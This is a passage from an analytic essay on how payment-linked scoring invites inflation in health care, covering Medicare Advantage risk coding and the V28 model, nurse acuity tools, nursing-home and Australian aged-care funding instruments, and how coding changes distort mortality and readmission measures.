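Coding also affects which insurers attract members. MedPAC gives an example of three plans that cover the same people at the same cost of $900 a month. The government multiplies a local benchmark by each plan's risk score, subtracts the $900, and gives the plan part of the difference for extra benefits. Plan A has a score of 0.97 and gets $15 a month per member. Plan B records more diagnoses, so it has a score of 1.03 and gets $52. Plan Z codes like Plan A but has the top quality rating of five stars, against 3.5 for the other two. Its quality bonus raises its payment to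 $49, which is still less than Plan B gets by recording more diagnoses.

How much of the $22 billion is upcoding depends on the definition. *Understanding and Addressing Upcoding* (Dowd, 2025) quotes a RAND Corporation definition that covers any coding at a higher level of complexity than would occur "if payment were unrelated to complexity". This includes coding real conditions that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. If upcoding means recording more than the facts support, only some of the $22 billion qualifies, and MedPAC says that the available data often do not allow it to separate the causes. Audits check whether medical records support the codes, not whether traditional Medicare would have recorded them.

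### The uniform cut and the V28 model

Since 2010, Congress has required the Medicare agency to reduce private insurers' risk scores, and the minimum cut has been 5.9% since 2018. The agency is allowed to cut more but never has.

The cut is the same for every insurer, but among the ten largest in 2024, coding ranged from about 8% below traditional Medicare to about 20% above. For a member who would bring in $12,000 if coded as in traditional Medicare, the insurer at the bottom of the range receives about $10,390 after the cut and the one at the top about $13,550. MedPAC calculates that a cut of 9.3% would remove the average difference from traditional Medicare in 2026, but it would lower both of these payments by the same proportion, so the heavier coder would still receive 30% more. About half of all insurers, with 16% of members, coded so lightly in 2024 that the existing cut left them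 underpaid for their members' diagnoses.

*Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage* (2025) estimates how much each of 193 insurers gained from differences in coding. The gains totaled $33 billion in 2021, and 42% went to UnitedHealth Group, AJMC (2025) reports. An insurer can record fewer diagnoses than its rivals and still face allegations that some of them are false. Kaiser Permanente's risk scores were below the industry average, but in early 2026 its affiliates agreed to pay $556 million to settle government allegations of upcoding, according to Healthcare Dive.

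The agency has had more success by changing which diagnoses count. Its new risk model, V28, replaced V24 in stages between 2024 and 2026. Adler, Feyman and Ippolito (2026) report in *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage* that the agency dropped about 2,000 codes it considered especially open to strategic use. The agency also gave diabetes the same points with or without complications, because private insurers reported complicated diabetes far more often than traditional Medicare did. It sharply narrowed the range of diagnoses that count as vascular disease, which was worth $3,620 a year in 2022 for an 80-year-old man.

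MedPAC applied both models to data from 2024. Under V24, private insurers' scores were about 18% above those of similar people in traditional Medicare, and under V28 about 9%. The change varied with how heavily an insurer had coded before:

| Insurer's coding under V24, compared with traditional Medicare | Average change under V28, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| More than 10% below | +0.3 |
| 0 to 10% below | −1.6 |
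| 0 to 5% above | −7.9 |
| 5 to 10% above | −5.0 |
| 10 to 15% above | −5.5 |
| 15 to 20% above | −8.5 |
| 20 to 25% above | −11.5 |
| More than 25% above | −23.3 |

V28 thus narrows the spread between insurers, which a uniform cut cannot do. But its cuts only roughly match how far each insurer was above traditional Medicare. Insurers 0 to 5% above it lost more than those 10 to 15% above it. Three insurers that were between 14.5% and 14.9% above it under V24 were 8.6%, 0.5% and 11.8% above it under V28. MedPAC commissioner Tamara Konetzka called V28 a "very blunt tool" at the meeting that Healthcare Dive covered.

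The money available for extra benefits reached a record in 2026 because insurers lowered their bids, although they had warned that lower payments would mean worse benefits. According to an analysis cited by KFF, insurers passed on 17% to 24% of the expected loss to members in the first two years of V28, through reduced benefits or higher charges.

The improvement may not last. After accounting for the 5.9% cut, the effect of coding on payments rose from about 4% in 2018 and 2019, the same as MedPAC's figure for 2026, to 10% by 2022. Correa and Patil, in *The Game(ing) isn’t Over*, expect a similar rise and point to companies that already sell training, manuals and AI software for coding under V28. MedPAC had only one year of V28 data, and its 2026 figure assumes that coding intensity grows by 0.7 points a year. Such projections can change a lot. In 2025 MedPAC estimated that year's coding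 intensity at 16.4%, before accounting for the cut, and a year later it lowered the estimate to 12.5%.

From 2027 the agency will also disregard diagnoses from chart reviews that insurers have not linked to a visit. It expects this to lower payments by 1.5%. But insurers may be able to link some of those reviews to visits, and linked reviews will still count. KFF found that unlinked reviews supplied only a third of the diagnoses that insurers added through chart reviews in 2022. Fiedler (2026) cites an estimate that unlinked reviews raised risk scores by 1.8% in 2021. Unless that effect has grown much since then, the agency seems to assume that insurers will keep only a small fraction of these diagnoses by linking them to visits.

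### The insurers' objections

Insurers argue that MedPAC exaggerates. In May 2025 their trade body, AHIP, pointed out that the Medicare agency analyses coding differences every year and had judged the minimum cut "sufficient". In January 2026, Albanese and three colleagues at the agency published an estimate based on applying V28 to 2022 data. They found that only 1.5 to 2.0 percentage points of the coding effect would have remained after the cut. In *MedPAC*, a memo for the lobby group Better Medicare Alliance, Buck (2026) compared this with MedPAC's earlier figure of 10% and concluded that the problem is much smaller than MedPAC says.

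The comparison doesn't work because the 10% is for V24, the model in force in 2022. The USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (2026) notes that the agency also arrived at 10% for that year under V24. By the agency's own numbers, the minimum cut was far too small in 2022.

The fair comparison is between the agency's 1.5 to 2.0 points for V28 in 2022 and MedPAC's 4% for V28 in 2026. Four years of growth at 0.7 points a year add nearly 3 points, enough to explain the difference. Adler and colleagues add that the agency's estimate assumes insurers will keep coding as before. Insurers probably won't, so the estimate likely overstates what V28 achieves in practice.

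MedPAC's assumption that the two populations are equally sick is easier to dispute. If private insurers' members are sicker than people of the same age and sex in traditional Medicare, MedPAC's estimate counts some real illness as coding intensity. Oseran and colleagues (2025), whom MedPAC cites, checked this with laboratory results and medical records. Diabetes was more common among private insurers' members, but obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and chronic kidney disease were not. Yet Kronick and colleagues (2025) found that private insurers reported obesity 96% more often than traditional Medicare did, and stage 3 kidney disease 56% more often. Other methods give slightly higher estimates than MedPAC's. Curto and colleagues (2025) allowed for differences in death rates and estimated coding intensity at 8.4% in 2014. Jacobs and Layton (2025) followed people who switched programmes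 and estimated it at 18.6% in 2021.

The selection estimate is less certain. MedPAC bases it on people who switched from traditional Medicare to a private plan, because complete spending records exist for them before the switch. Brian Miller, another commissioner, calls them a "narrow and biased sample", though he agrees that the government overpays some plans. *Advancing the measurement of favorable selection in Medicare Advantage* reaches a different figure and questions MedPAC's assumption that, among people who joined in the same year, those who switched are selected in the same way as those who did not. MedPAC applies that assumption separately to people who died and people who survived, but those who switched may also differ from those who did not in other ways that affect spending.

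An AHIP-supported study by the health data company Inovalon found that private insurers attract people who cost more than expected. It followed 10,287 people who joined a private plan at around 65 and stayed in it for two years. USC Schaeffer Center replies that these recent retirees cannot represent all 35.5 million members, many of whom joined later or qualify because of a disability. Neither side is disinterested, since Paul Ginsburg, who co-wrote the reply, is a former vice chair of MedPAC. The dispute matters much more for the $57 billion than for the $22 billion, which MedPAC estimates by a different method.

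### Software that finds and writes diagnoses

In Frankel and Kartik's formula, a score rises with gaming ability, and much of that ability is clerical. Somebody has to notice a condition, describe it in words that fit a code, and enter the code. Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin (2016), in *How do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?*, found that after Medicare's 2007 reform required more detailed documentation, hospitals with electronic medical records reported relatively more top codes than hospitals without them. Since complete reporting costs money, hospitals may leave severe illness uncoded when the paperwork is too much trouble.

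AI tools that draft clinical notes are likely to make it even easier to document more diagnoses. They typically record the conversation between doctor and patient and write a note for the doctor to approve, and some also suggest codes. Where a tired doctor might have written only about the knee pain that brought the patient in, the draft may also mention the diabetes and kidney disease that came up in passing. In Medicare Advantage, both can raise the next year's payment. If these tools have the same effect as electronic records did, coding intensity will rise even where doctors' views of their patients haven't changed. It will also rise unevenly, because some practices will adopt the tools before others, and uneven coding distorts comparisons the most.

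MedPAC reports that some insurers and contractors already use AI on finished records to pick out the charts most likely to produce revenue. Even if every diagnosis found this way is true, the totals will be too high unless someone looks equally hard for diagnoses that should be removed. Several lawsuits allege that insurers reviewed charts in this one-sided way.

An auditor cannot easily check the accuracy of AI-drafted notes by comparing them with the diagnosis codes, because the same software may have produced both. Blood tests and prescriptions are a more independent check, as they were for the insurers' claims about sicker members. Suppose practices that use the software record 20% more kidney disease. If blood tests confirm the extra cases, the old records were incomplete, and if they don't, the software introduced errors that doctors missed. Medicare could overpay even if the extra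 cases are real, because it would be applying points estimated from less complete records to patients with more complete ones.

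## Care-need scores that set both funding and staffing

A diagnosis code is a poor guide to how many nurses a ward needs on a given shift, since two people with pneumonia may need very different amounts of help. Many hospitals therefore also score how much nursing each patient needs, as the nurse did for Mrs Ellis. The nurses who give these scores also do the work, so a high score can benefit them by bringing in another colleague, even if no money changes hands.

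### How ticks on a screen become hours of care

Massachusetts General Hospital's *Intensive Care Unit*, a submission for state certification from December 2015, describes one such tool. Massachusetts had recently passed a law requiring hospitals to adjust staffing in intensive care to patients' acuity. The hospital used QuadraMed's AcuityPlus software, which lists 22 indicators. The patient's own nurse ticks those that apply when the patient arrives and once a day. One indicator is for patients who depend on staff for washing, eating and moving, and another is for patients who need at least four people to move or bathe them. Four alternative indicators record how often a nurse must check the patient's condition, from every four hours to every half hour.

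Each indicator is worth points based on how well it predicts the need for care, and the total determines which of six types the patient belongs to. QuadraMed counts a type 2 patient as one unit of workload and weights the other types in proportion to the hours of care they need.

| Patient type | Units of workload | Hours of direct care in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0–4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 4–7 |
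| 3 | 1.5 | 7–10 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 10–14 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 14–20 |
| 6 | 4.6 | 20 or more |

Each ward then sets its staff hours per unit, based on factors such as its layout and how experienced its staff are. In the hospital's example, the ward sets 6.0 hours, so Mr M, a type 4 patient, should get 2.3 × 6.0 = 13.8 hours of care a day, or 6.9 hours in each twelve-hour shift. Registered nurses supply 85% of that and assistants the rest. The total for all patients is the staffing the ward should ask for, but the hospital treats it as a guide and leaves the final decision to the nurses' judgement.

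If Mr M had scored just below the threshold for type 4, he would have been type 3 and allotted 9.0 hours of care a day. A single tick near the boundary can therefore add 4.8 hours a day. On a ward with ten such patients, one generous tick for each would add 48 hours, or four twelve-hour shifts.

Nurses have to use judgement when ticking several of the indicators. The tool has one indicator for patients who need emotional support and a more heavily weighted one for those who need it at least hourly for most of the day, and support for the family can count too. In one of the hospital's sample cases, an eight-year-old girl with a throat abscess is crying with pain, and her mother keeps asking whether her daughter will get worse. The girl's nurse ticks the hourly indicator, which seems reasonable. Another nurse might have thought a few conversations a shift were enough, and a week later nobody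 could establish which of them was right.

QuadraMed developed the tool with more than thirty institutions, using over 8,600 patient classifications, and compared its results with experts' estimates of the care that patients needed. Clinical experts collected much of the data, and they presumably were not trying to get more staff for their own shifts. The tests are good evidence that the indicators can predict workload, but weaker evidence that they still do so once staffing depends on them.

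These scores can also serve financial purposes. *Nursing workload, nurse staffing methodologies and tools*, by Griffiths, Saville and colleagues (2020), lists pricing, budgeting and billing among the uses of staffing tools. According to Brown's *Visual acuity*, a system for tracking patients' dependency on nurses at Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust, could also make cost allocation much more accurate. *Measuring nursing dependency*, guidance from HFMA, an association of health finance managers, describes costing a patient's stay by hours on the ward, weighted by acuity, as the "gold standard". Acuity data are a better basis for costing than a flat charge per day, but a ward with high scores may then find it easier to defend its budget as well as its roster.

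### Acuity creep

When staffing depends on the score, nurses who have just worked a short-staffed week have a good reason to choose the higher-need option when two seem to fit. Scores can then gradually rise even though patients are no sicker. Some nurses call this "acuity creep". In *Nursing Acuity*, a thread on the forum allnurses, one poster asks for a system without it, and another asks what the term means.

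There is little direct evidence. American Nurse's *Acuity-Adjusted Staffing* (2016), a report on a roundtable sponsored by the software company Cerner, says that with earlier systems nurse leaders hesitated to adjust staffing because nurses rated every patient as having "high needs". This is a recollection, and the report goes on to praise newer technology.

More data come from England, where the most widely used staffing tool, the Safer Nursing Care Tool, sorts patients into five levels. Meredith, Saville and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Nurse Workload Using a Predictive Model From Routine Hospital Data*, examined almost 1.5 million of these ratings from a single hospital trust between 2017 and 2020. On general and high-care wards, nurses put 17% of patients at level 0, for stable patients with ordinary needs, and 59% at level 1b, for stable patients who depend more heavily on nurses.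 The researchers suggest that some wards may have chosen 1b over 0 to improve their chances of getting more staff. They also offer an innocent explanation, that dependent patients tend to stay longer and so receive more daily ratings. The tool was also new to the hospital, so some nurses may have misapplied it.

Evidence from trends is no clearer. In *Patient Acuity*, a chapter of an American handbook for nurses, Jennings reviewed research from 1995 to 2005 and found that most papers merely asserted that patients were getting sicker. Only four studies had checked, all outside the United States. In one, the average case-mix index of hospital patients in Ontario rose by 17% in five years, and the number of patients in the most complex group rose by 144%. Jennings counts this as evidence of rising acuity. But the title of that study, Preyra's *Coding response to a case-mix measurement system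 based on multiple diagnoses*, suggests that hospitals' coding explains at least some of the rise.

Measuring creep requires knowing the right score, and researchers have no agreed way to find it. In one comparison that Griffiths and colleagues cite, five staffing systems applied to the same 256 patients gave average estimates ranging from 6.65 to 11.18 hours of care per patient per day. On a ward of 20 patients, that is a difference of about 90 hours a day, or between seven and eight twelve-hour shifts, so the choice of system could support a case for either more or fewer staff. However, the five sets of estimates correlated highly, which means they mostly ranked patients' needs in a similar order. A hospital can therefore use such a tool with some confidence to share out the nurses it has, but with much less confidence to decide how many to employ.

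### When managers stop believing the scores

A manager who suspects creep may discount high scores and eventually ignore them. Another nurse on the allnurses thread had liked a homemade system that timed each task, but the administration staffed the ward with far fewer nurses than it indicated. Jennings lists a lack of credibility among both nurses and administrators as a main weakness of these tools.

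Allen, Jacob and colleagues observed staffing meetings and interviewed nurses and managers at six health organisations in England and Wales for *It's not just about the numbers* (2023). Scores mattered most in the twice-yearly reviews that set each ward's normal staffing, because managers needed figures to support requests for money. Even there, some nurses saw little point in them. One senior nurse said the process added half an hour of paperwork to a busy ward sister's day "for exactly the same establishment" (the same number of posts). A matron was sure her acuity scores would never bring her extra nurses, because there was no money for them.

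Day to day, experienced nurses' judgement usually overrode the scores. One clinical lead told the researchers that 90% of the time "you don't bring the data into it". Suspicion that the scores were too high was only one reason. One ward had three mental health patients who each needed a member of staff at their side, which the tool did not count, so the ward appeared to have staff to spare. Nurses put off updating the data when they were busiest, so the records could be least reliable when they were most needed. A score that misses real work also loses credibility, so distrust of the scores is not in itself evidence of creep.

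Once managers ignore the scores, nurses have less reason to score carefully, and the scores become even less reliable. A manager who wrongly dismisses a high score could leave a ward dangerously short of nurses. Griffiths and colleagues cite a study of one English hospital trust in which registered nurse staffing below the level planned with the Safer Nursing Care Tool was associated with a 9% higher hazard of death. Risk fell steadily as staffing rose, with no sign of a threshold at the recommended level, so even an exaggerated score may help patients by bringing in another nurse. If the hospital has a fixed number of nurses, though, she has to come from another ward.

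Some managers get round the problem by learning whom to trust. An associate nurse director told Allen and colleagues that certain wards "always wanted help" while others, under a capable sister, reorganised their work and coped. In Frankel and Kartik's terms, this director was estimating each ward's gaming ability and adjusting for it, which a uniform discount cannot do. This approach depends on knowing the people involved, and an agency that pays thousands of care homes doesn't know them. It also risks penalising wards that always want help because they are always short of staff.

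### Scores computed from routine records

If the form is the problem, hospitals could drop it and calculate the score from data that staff already record. Some American hospitals now do this with software that awards points for the medicines, wound care, assessments and other tasks in a patient's electronic record, and updates the total throughout the shift.

This makes creep harder, since a nurse can't raise the score by ticking one box. But she writes much of the record herself. If hourly checks earn more points than two-hourly ones, she can write her notes to show hourly checks, or actually make more checks than the patient needs. She has less control over doctors' orders and laboratory results.

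People don't necessarily trust the calculated scores more. *Evaluation of Electronic Health Record–Generated Work Intensity Scores* (Womack, Warren and colleagues, 2021) tested one system on six units of an American teaching hospital. The researchers added up the scores of each nurse's assigned patients. About four hours into the shift, they asked the nurse, who could not see the scores, whether the assignment was appropriate. Across answers from 2,521 shifts, higher scores went with less satisfaction, but the correlation was only between −0.09 and −0.23, depending on the unit.

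The result probably understates how well the scores measure workload. About 95% of the answers were favourable, which left little variation to predict, and a nurse may not want to admit to a colleague that she can't cope. The hospital had also not yet adapted the software from the vendor's standard settings. Still, a charge nurse who assigns patients to nurses has good reason to check these scores against what she sees on the ward.

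A hospital can make its scores more accurate by asking its nurses. UCLA Health's *Nurses’ feedback drives evolution of workload acuity tool* describes a system in use since 2021, which the organisation checks every year against nurses' ratings of their patients. In early 2024, the check found that agreement had fallen from 98% to just under 90%. Regular checks can catch errors as care changes. But if the hospital revises the tool whenever nurses consider its scores too low, nurses regain some of the influence over scores that they lost when the calculation became automatic.

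Meredith and colleagues built a model to predict a ward's staffing needs from its patients' ages, diagnoses, admissions, transfers and severity of illness on arrival. When tested on nurses' assessments that had not been used to build it, the model was off by 4.9% on average and explained 65% of the variance. It tended to underestimate the heaviest workloads, such as those in surgical high care and on the kidney transplant ward. The researchers expect automation to remove or reduce a source of bias.

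The model would remove only some of the exaggeration, because it learned from the nurses' own ratings. If every ward had rated its patients 10% too high, the model would have learned to do the same. It can reduce exaggeration by one ward that others with similar patients don't share. By Frankel and Kartik's reasoning, such differences do the most harm to comparisons. The model also uses diagnoses, which hospitals have an incentive to record generously when payment depends on them.

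### One assessment in American nursing homes

American nursing homes are closer to Mrs Ellis's case, because money, care and reputation all depend on the same form. In homes that take Medicare or Medicaid patients, staff assess every resident on arrival and at intervals afterwards, using a form called the Minimum Data Set. It covers walking, eating, memory, mood, diagnoses, falls, pressure sores and much else. The home uses it to plan care. Medicare, which mostly covers short stays after hospital, uses it to set payment, as do many state Medicaid programmes for long stays. The federal government also uses it in the star ratings that families consult when choosing a home.

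These uses sometimes give a home conflicting incentives. Recording that a new resident can barely walk may raise the payment, and it also makes any later improvement look larger. Recording a pressure sore can raise the payment but damages the home's quality rating. The staffing rating compares the hours staff work with the hours expected from residents' recorded needs, so exaggerating those needs makes a home's staffing look worse. A home that wanted to game the form would therefore overstate some problems and leave out others, and correcting the total score would not undo those distortions.

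The form also recorded minutes of therapy, and until 1 October 2019 Medicare's payment for rehabilitation patients depended largely on these minutes. The top therapy category began at 720 minutes a week of physical, occupational and speech therapy combined. Raising a patient's therapy from 700 minutes to 720 earned the home a good deal more, but going on to 800 added nothing to this part of the payment. From that October, Medicare based payment on the patient's diagnosis, physical function and other characteristics. More therapy no longer brought in more money, but it still took up a therapist's time.

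Therapy fell quickly, from about 91 minutes per patient per day in the last year of the old system to about 62 in the first year of the new one, according to the Medicare agency, though Covid-19 arrived halfway through that year. *Association Between the Patient Driven Payment Model and Therapy Utilization and Patient Outcomes in US Skilled Nursing Facilities* (Rahman, White and colleagues, 2022) found a smaller drop, of about 13%, among people recovering from hip fractures. It found no detectable change in how often patients went back to hospital or in how well they functioned on discharge.

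The simplest reading is that homes had been giving some therapy because of the payment threshold and patients could do without it. The evidence on readmissions is more convincing than the evidence on function at discharge, because hospitals bill for readmissions separately, whereas the homes' own staff rate function. Average results could also hide harm to a minority of patients who needed the lost sessions. The new system also had a weakness, because homes now gained from recording conditions such as depression and swallowing problems. Total payments were higher than Medicare had intended, and it later cut rates by 4.6% over two years.

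### Australia's Aged Care Funding Instrument

Until independent assessments replaced it in October 2022, Australian care homes scored their own residents on the Aged Care Funding Instrument. The Australian Government's *Residential aged care funding arrangements*, an impact statement from 2021, sets out how it worked and why the government wanted to be rid of it. Once a resident had lived in the home for at least seven days, a nurse or an outside consultant rated her needs in three areas as nil, low, medium or high. Each rating had a daily price, given here in Australian dollars for the year to June 2021:

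| Area of need | Nil | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily living | $0 | $38.28 | $83.36 | $115.49 |
| Behaviour | $0 | $8.75 | $18.14 | $37.81 |
| Complex health care | $0 | $16.98 | $48.37 | $69.84 |

Raising a resident's rating for daily living, which includes washing, eating and walking, from medium to high brought the home another $32.13 a day, or about $11,700 a year. This whole basic subsidy depended on the ratings. Yet a later study of homes found that staff spent only about half their time on care tailored to individual residents, and the rest on shared work such as supervision at night. A night nurse costs the same whether one resident is rated medium or high. Because the subsidy had to cover shared work too, a higher rating was likely to bring in more money than the extra care cost.

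In 2018–19, homes spent an average of $842 a bed on specialist staff and consultants for claims based on the ratings, according to data the accountancy firm StewartBrown collected from 80 providers. At that rate, homes across the country would spend about $200 million a year. Some consultants worked on a "no win no fee" basis, so they too gained from a higher score.

In 2015 and 2016 the government had to add a total of $3.8 billion to its five-year spending forecasts, but its analysts could not find a matching rise in frailty. Claims had grown mainly in complex health care and only in some parts of the sector, whereas a general decline in residents' health would probably have raised them more widely. The growth also coincided with the spread of specialist claims coordinators and of services that let homes compare their claims with others'. Homes seem to have become better at gaming the scores,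 some more than others.

In 2018–19, government reviewers found that 42% of the claims they checked overstated the resident's needs, and the corrections came to $75 million. From April to June 2019, they reviewed 1,808 claims at 221 homes, lowering 708, raising 7 and leaving 1,093 unchanged.

The government does not present these claims as a random sample, and a department trying to recover money would sensibly look first where it expected errors. The error rate among all claims could therefore be much lower than 42%. Honest mistakes should go both ways, but reviewers who start with suspiciously high claims will mostly find overstatement even if other homes often claim too little, which could explain the ratio of 708 to 7. The share of claims lowered ranged from 24% in Western Australia to 51% in New South Wales and the capital territory, but the figures don't show whether the homes or the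 way claims were chosen differed.

Independently of the reviews, researchers at the University of Wollongong calculated that the instrument explained only 20% of the variation in what it cost to care for different residents. Homes could therefore gain financially by choosing residents who scored high but cost little, while people with expensive needs risked being turned away. Gaming doesn't fully explain the instrument's poor match with costs. The government had not recalibrated the instrument as care changed, and the instrument rated memory and mobility separately, although a confused resident who can walk may need quite different care from one who can't. Nobody has worked out how much of the unexplained 80% comes from poor design and how much from inflated ratings.

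### Treatment that fitted the form

Some of the money depended on what staff did, as it had with therapy minutes in the United States. Homes routinely gave many residents four twenty-minute sessions of physiotherapy for pain, because this attracted a high rate of funding. The Australian Government points out that many residents have very thin skin, which the treatment can inflame. Light exercise might have suited them better, but it brought no specific funding, and homes did not offer it.

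An auditor who checked the records against the physiotherapist's diary might have found every entry correct, because the resident had received four sessions. But the assumption that she received them because she needed them was false, and the auditor's check could not test it.

The same rules gave homes a reason to let residents become less mobile, as the form did with Mrs Ellis's walking practice. The impact statement describes this as an incentive and gives no count of residents harmed, so it is weaker evidence than the physiotherapy.

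The link to treatment also distorted comparisons between places. In 2018–19 the average subsidy was $179.20 a day in cities, compared with $152.28 to $163.53 in outer regional to very remote areas. Some of this gap may reflect real differences between residents. But remote homes often could not find the physiotherapists whose sessions earned the highest rates, and small ones could not afford claims specialists. An official who relied on the scores alone might have concluded that people in remote areas needed less care.

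### The providers' case

Care homes had a serious argument on their side, because wages made up nearly 70% of their costs and had grown about twice as fast as the subsidy rates, which the government raised each year. To use invented figures, if wages rise by 3% a year and the rates by 1.5%, then after eight years a home with the same residents and the same scores can buy 11% less staff time with its subsidy. Its manager might well see a more generous reading of the form as the only way to keep the same number of carers.

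On average, though, homes more than made up the gap. Between 2008–09 and 2016–17, the subsidy paid per resident per day grew nearly three times as much as wage and price indices. Some of that growth may have occurred because residents were frailer. The government concedes that the instrument could not show how much of the growth came from residents' needs and how much from the way homes claimed, including claims made in response to the low yearly increases.

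The government's response made the problem worse for some homes. When claims rose unexpectedly, it held down the yearly increases or changed the instrument's rules. Like Medicare's uniform cut to insurers' risk scores, holding down the increases affected every home, whether or not it had raised its ratings. A home that had kept scoring its residents cautiously had gained nothing from the rise in claims and now had less money to pay its staff.

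## What inflated scores do to other users of the same data

The Australian homes that scored their residents cautiously could see how other homes' claims affected their income, but many people who rely on care records never deal with the payer. Regulators use diagnosis codes to look for hospitals where too many patients die, and patients may look up the results before an operation. Researchers use the same codes to find out whether a policy worked. These calculations can go wrong when coding habits change, even if every new code is accurate.

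### Actual and expected deaths

To account for differences between hospitals' patients, statisticians divide a hospital's deaths by the number they would expect from its patients' ages and recorded illnesses, then multiply by 100. A ratio of 120 means 20% more deaths than expected.

The expected number of deaths comes from the records of all hospitals. Suppose that nationally 9% of patients with recorded heart failure die in hospital, compared with 5.25% of other patients. One hospital admits 1,000 patients and records heart failure in 200 of them. Its expected number is 18 deaths among those 200 and 42 among the other 800, or 60 in all. Sixty patients die, so its ratio is 100.

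The next year it admits 1,000 patients who are just as sick, and again 60 die. The hospital has hired more coders because a recorded complication now brings in more money, and they record heart failure in 400 patients. The expected number of deaths rises to 67.5 (36 plus 31.5), and the ratio falls to 89. The hospital now appears to have 11% fewer deaths than expected. The extra 200 patients do have heart failure, but just as many patients had it the year before without it being recorded.

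Something similar happened on a smaller scale across England. In *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?*, Jacques, Fotheringham and colleagues (2013) calculated a ratio that covers deaths in hospital and within 30 days of discharge. They assigned the same risk to patients with the same codes throughout the period. The ratio fell by 24%, from 112 to 85, but by only 18%, from 108 to 89, when they ignored patients' additional illnesses. The share of patients with such illnesses on record had risen from 26% to 35%, which the researchers thought was mostly due to better recording. Most of the improvement did not depend on those codes, though, and deaths per 100 admissions also fell, from 4.7 to 4.0.

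The ratio can also get worse for no medical reason. At one Shropshire trust (an organisation that runs one or more public hospitals), it rose from 99 to 118 in a year. In *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio*, Mohammed and Stevens (2013) plotted actual and expected deaths separately and found that actual deaths had been steady while expected deaths had fallen. Anyone who saw only the ratio would have looked for a decline in care.

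### The American readmissions penalty

In March 2010, Congress created a programme to penalise hospitals whose Medicare patients were readmitted too often within 30 days of discharge. The penalties began in October 2012 for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, and were capped at 1% of a hospital's Medicare payments at first and 3% from 2015. Readmission rates, adjusted for recorded illness, fell quickly before the penalties began, and many people took this as proof that well-aimed financial incentives work.

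Andrew Ibrahim, a surgeon, and colleagues disputed this in 2018. They attributed 63% of the fall to the way hospitals coded diagnoses, according to the University of Michigan's *Hospital readmission reduction*. Patients looked sicker on paper, which raised the expected number of readmissions. The study did not establish why they looked sicker.

*Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare’s Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated* (Ody, Msall and colleagues, 2019) gives a mundane explanation. Until the end of 2010, the electronic claim form had room for nine diagnoses, plus a tenth for the cause of an injury. A new version, which most hospitals adopted in January 2011, had room for 25. In November 2010, 81% of admissions listed nine or ten diagnoses, which suggests that many hospitals had been running out of space. In January 2011, 70% listed eleven or more.

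To measure the effect, the researchers calculated each patient's risk twice, once from all the codes and once from only the first nine on each claim. The two versions of the readmission rate were practically identical until December 2010 and diverged after that. With all the codes, the rate fell 1.04 percentage points a year faster between the law's passage and the first penalties than it had before the law. With nine codes, it fell 0.54 points a year faster, so the new form accounted for 48% of the apparent acceleration in the decline.

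That still left an extra fall of 1.35 points over thirty months, from a rate of about 20.5%. But readmissions also fell for conditions the programme did not cover, and at small rural hospitals that were exempt from it. Earlier researchers had found a bigger fall where the penalties applied, partly because they counted percentage points. The penalised group had started with a higher rate, and a 10% cut takes two points off a rate of 20% but one point off a rate of 10%. When Ody and colleagues compared proportional falls instead, they found no significant difference. They concluded that either the programme had no effect, or it reduced readmissions everywhere by about half as much as people had thought. Ibrahim thought the effect was at best "maybe half the magnitude we think" (quoted in Advisory Board, 2019).

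MedPAC defended the programme with raw readmission rates, which are not adjusted for illness and so do not depend on diagnosis codes. Across all conditions, the raw rate fell from 16.7% in 2010 to 15.6% in 2016. (MedPAC first published 15.0% for 2016, but that figure left out patients who returned after the financial year ended.) It also argued that patients really had become sicker, in which case the raw figures understate the improvement. Heart failure admissions per head fell by 9.1% between 2010 and 2017, probably because doctors were treating more of the milder cases outside hospital. The share of heart failure patients who went home without needing home health care also fell, from 49.1% to 45.1%. MedPAC concluded that the programme had worked, but said it was hard to tell how much of the fall in adjusted rates came from coding.

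The raw rates are good evidence that fewer patients came back, but weak evidence that the penalty was the reason, since readmissions also fell among patients it did not cover. A later study, *Association between Medicare’s Hospital Readmission Reduction Program and readmission rates across hospitals by medicare bed share*, gives another reason to doubt the penalty's effect. Hospitals with a large share of Medicare patients did not cut readmissions more than hospitals with a small share, even though they had the most to lose.

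All of this could have happened without hospitals gaming the measure. The programme calculates risk largely from the previous year's claims, so a hospital would have had to exaggerate illnesses well before the admission that counted. The extra codes also seem to have contained real information. Sukul, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity of Illness*, found that the average number of recorded conditions jumped by 18.4% on 1 January 2011. Recorded conditions improved predictions of readmission slightly more after the change than before it, whereas padding should have made readmissions harder to predict. However, the jump was biggest at large hospitals, so even an innocent change to a form altered how hospitals compared with one another.

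### Palliative care codes in England

A more bitter dispute arose in England, where some hospitals changed their coding far more than others. Brian Jarman of Imperial College London had developed the Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio, which the company Dr Foster Intelligence used in an annual guide to hospitals. The ratio adjusted for palliative care, which aims to keep people comfortable when doctors cannot cure them, so that hospitals would not be blamed for failing to save people who had come there to die. This adjustment meant that a single code greatly increased a patient's expected risk of death.

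Straight Statistics' *The coding maze*, by the journalist Nigel Hawkes, reports that hospitals applied the palliative care code to fewer than 400 deaths a month in 2004 and to 1,800 a month by 2009. By the spring of 2009, the national average was 11.3% of deaths, but five hospitals used the code for more than 30%. At Walsall, where the mortality ratio had fallen by more than 30% in three years, the medical director thought that palliative coding accounted for a third of the improvement. Basildon and Thurrock recruited more coders after learning that it had the worst mortality ratio in England.

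The most embarrassing case was Mid Staffordshire. *Patient coding and the ratings game* (Hawkes, 2010) reports that Dr Foster's guide ranked it ninth in England for safety in 2009, while the official regulator was calling it "appalling". Its mortality ratio for broken hips was 19.87, which implied that patients there were about a fifth as likely to die as those in the average hospital. The trust told Hawkes that better coding was the cause. Elderly people with a broken hip often catch pneumonia in hospital, and if coders make pneumonia the main diagnosis, the death no longer counts against the hip unit. Jarman calculated that the trust had recorded broken hips as the main diagnosis 70% less often in 2008–09 than in the year before.

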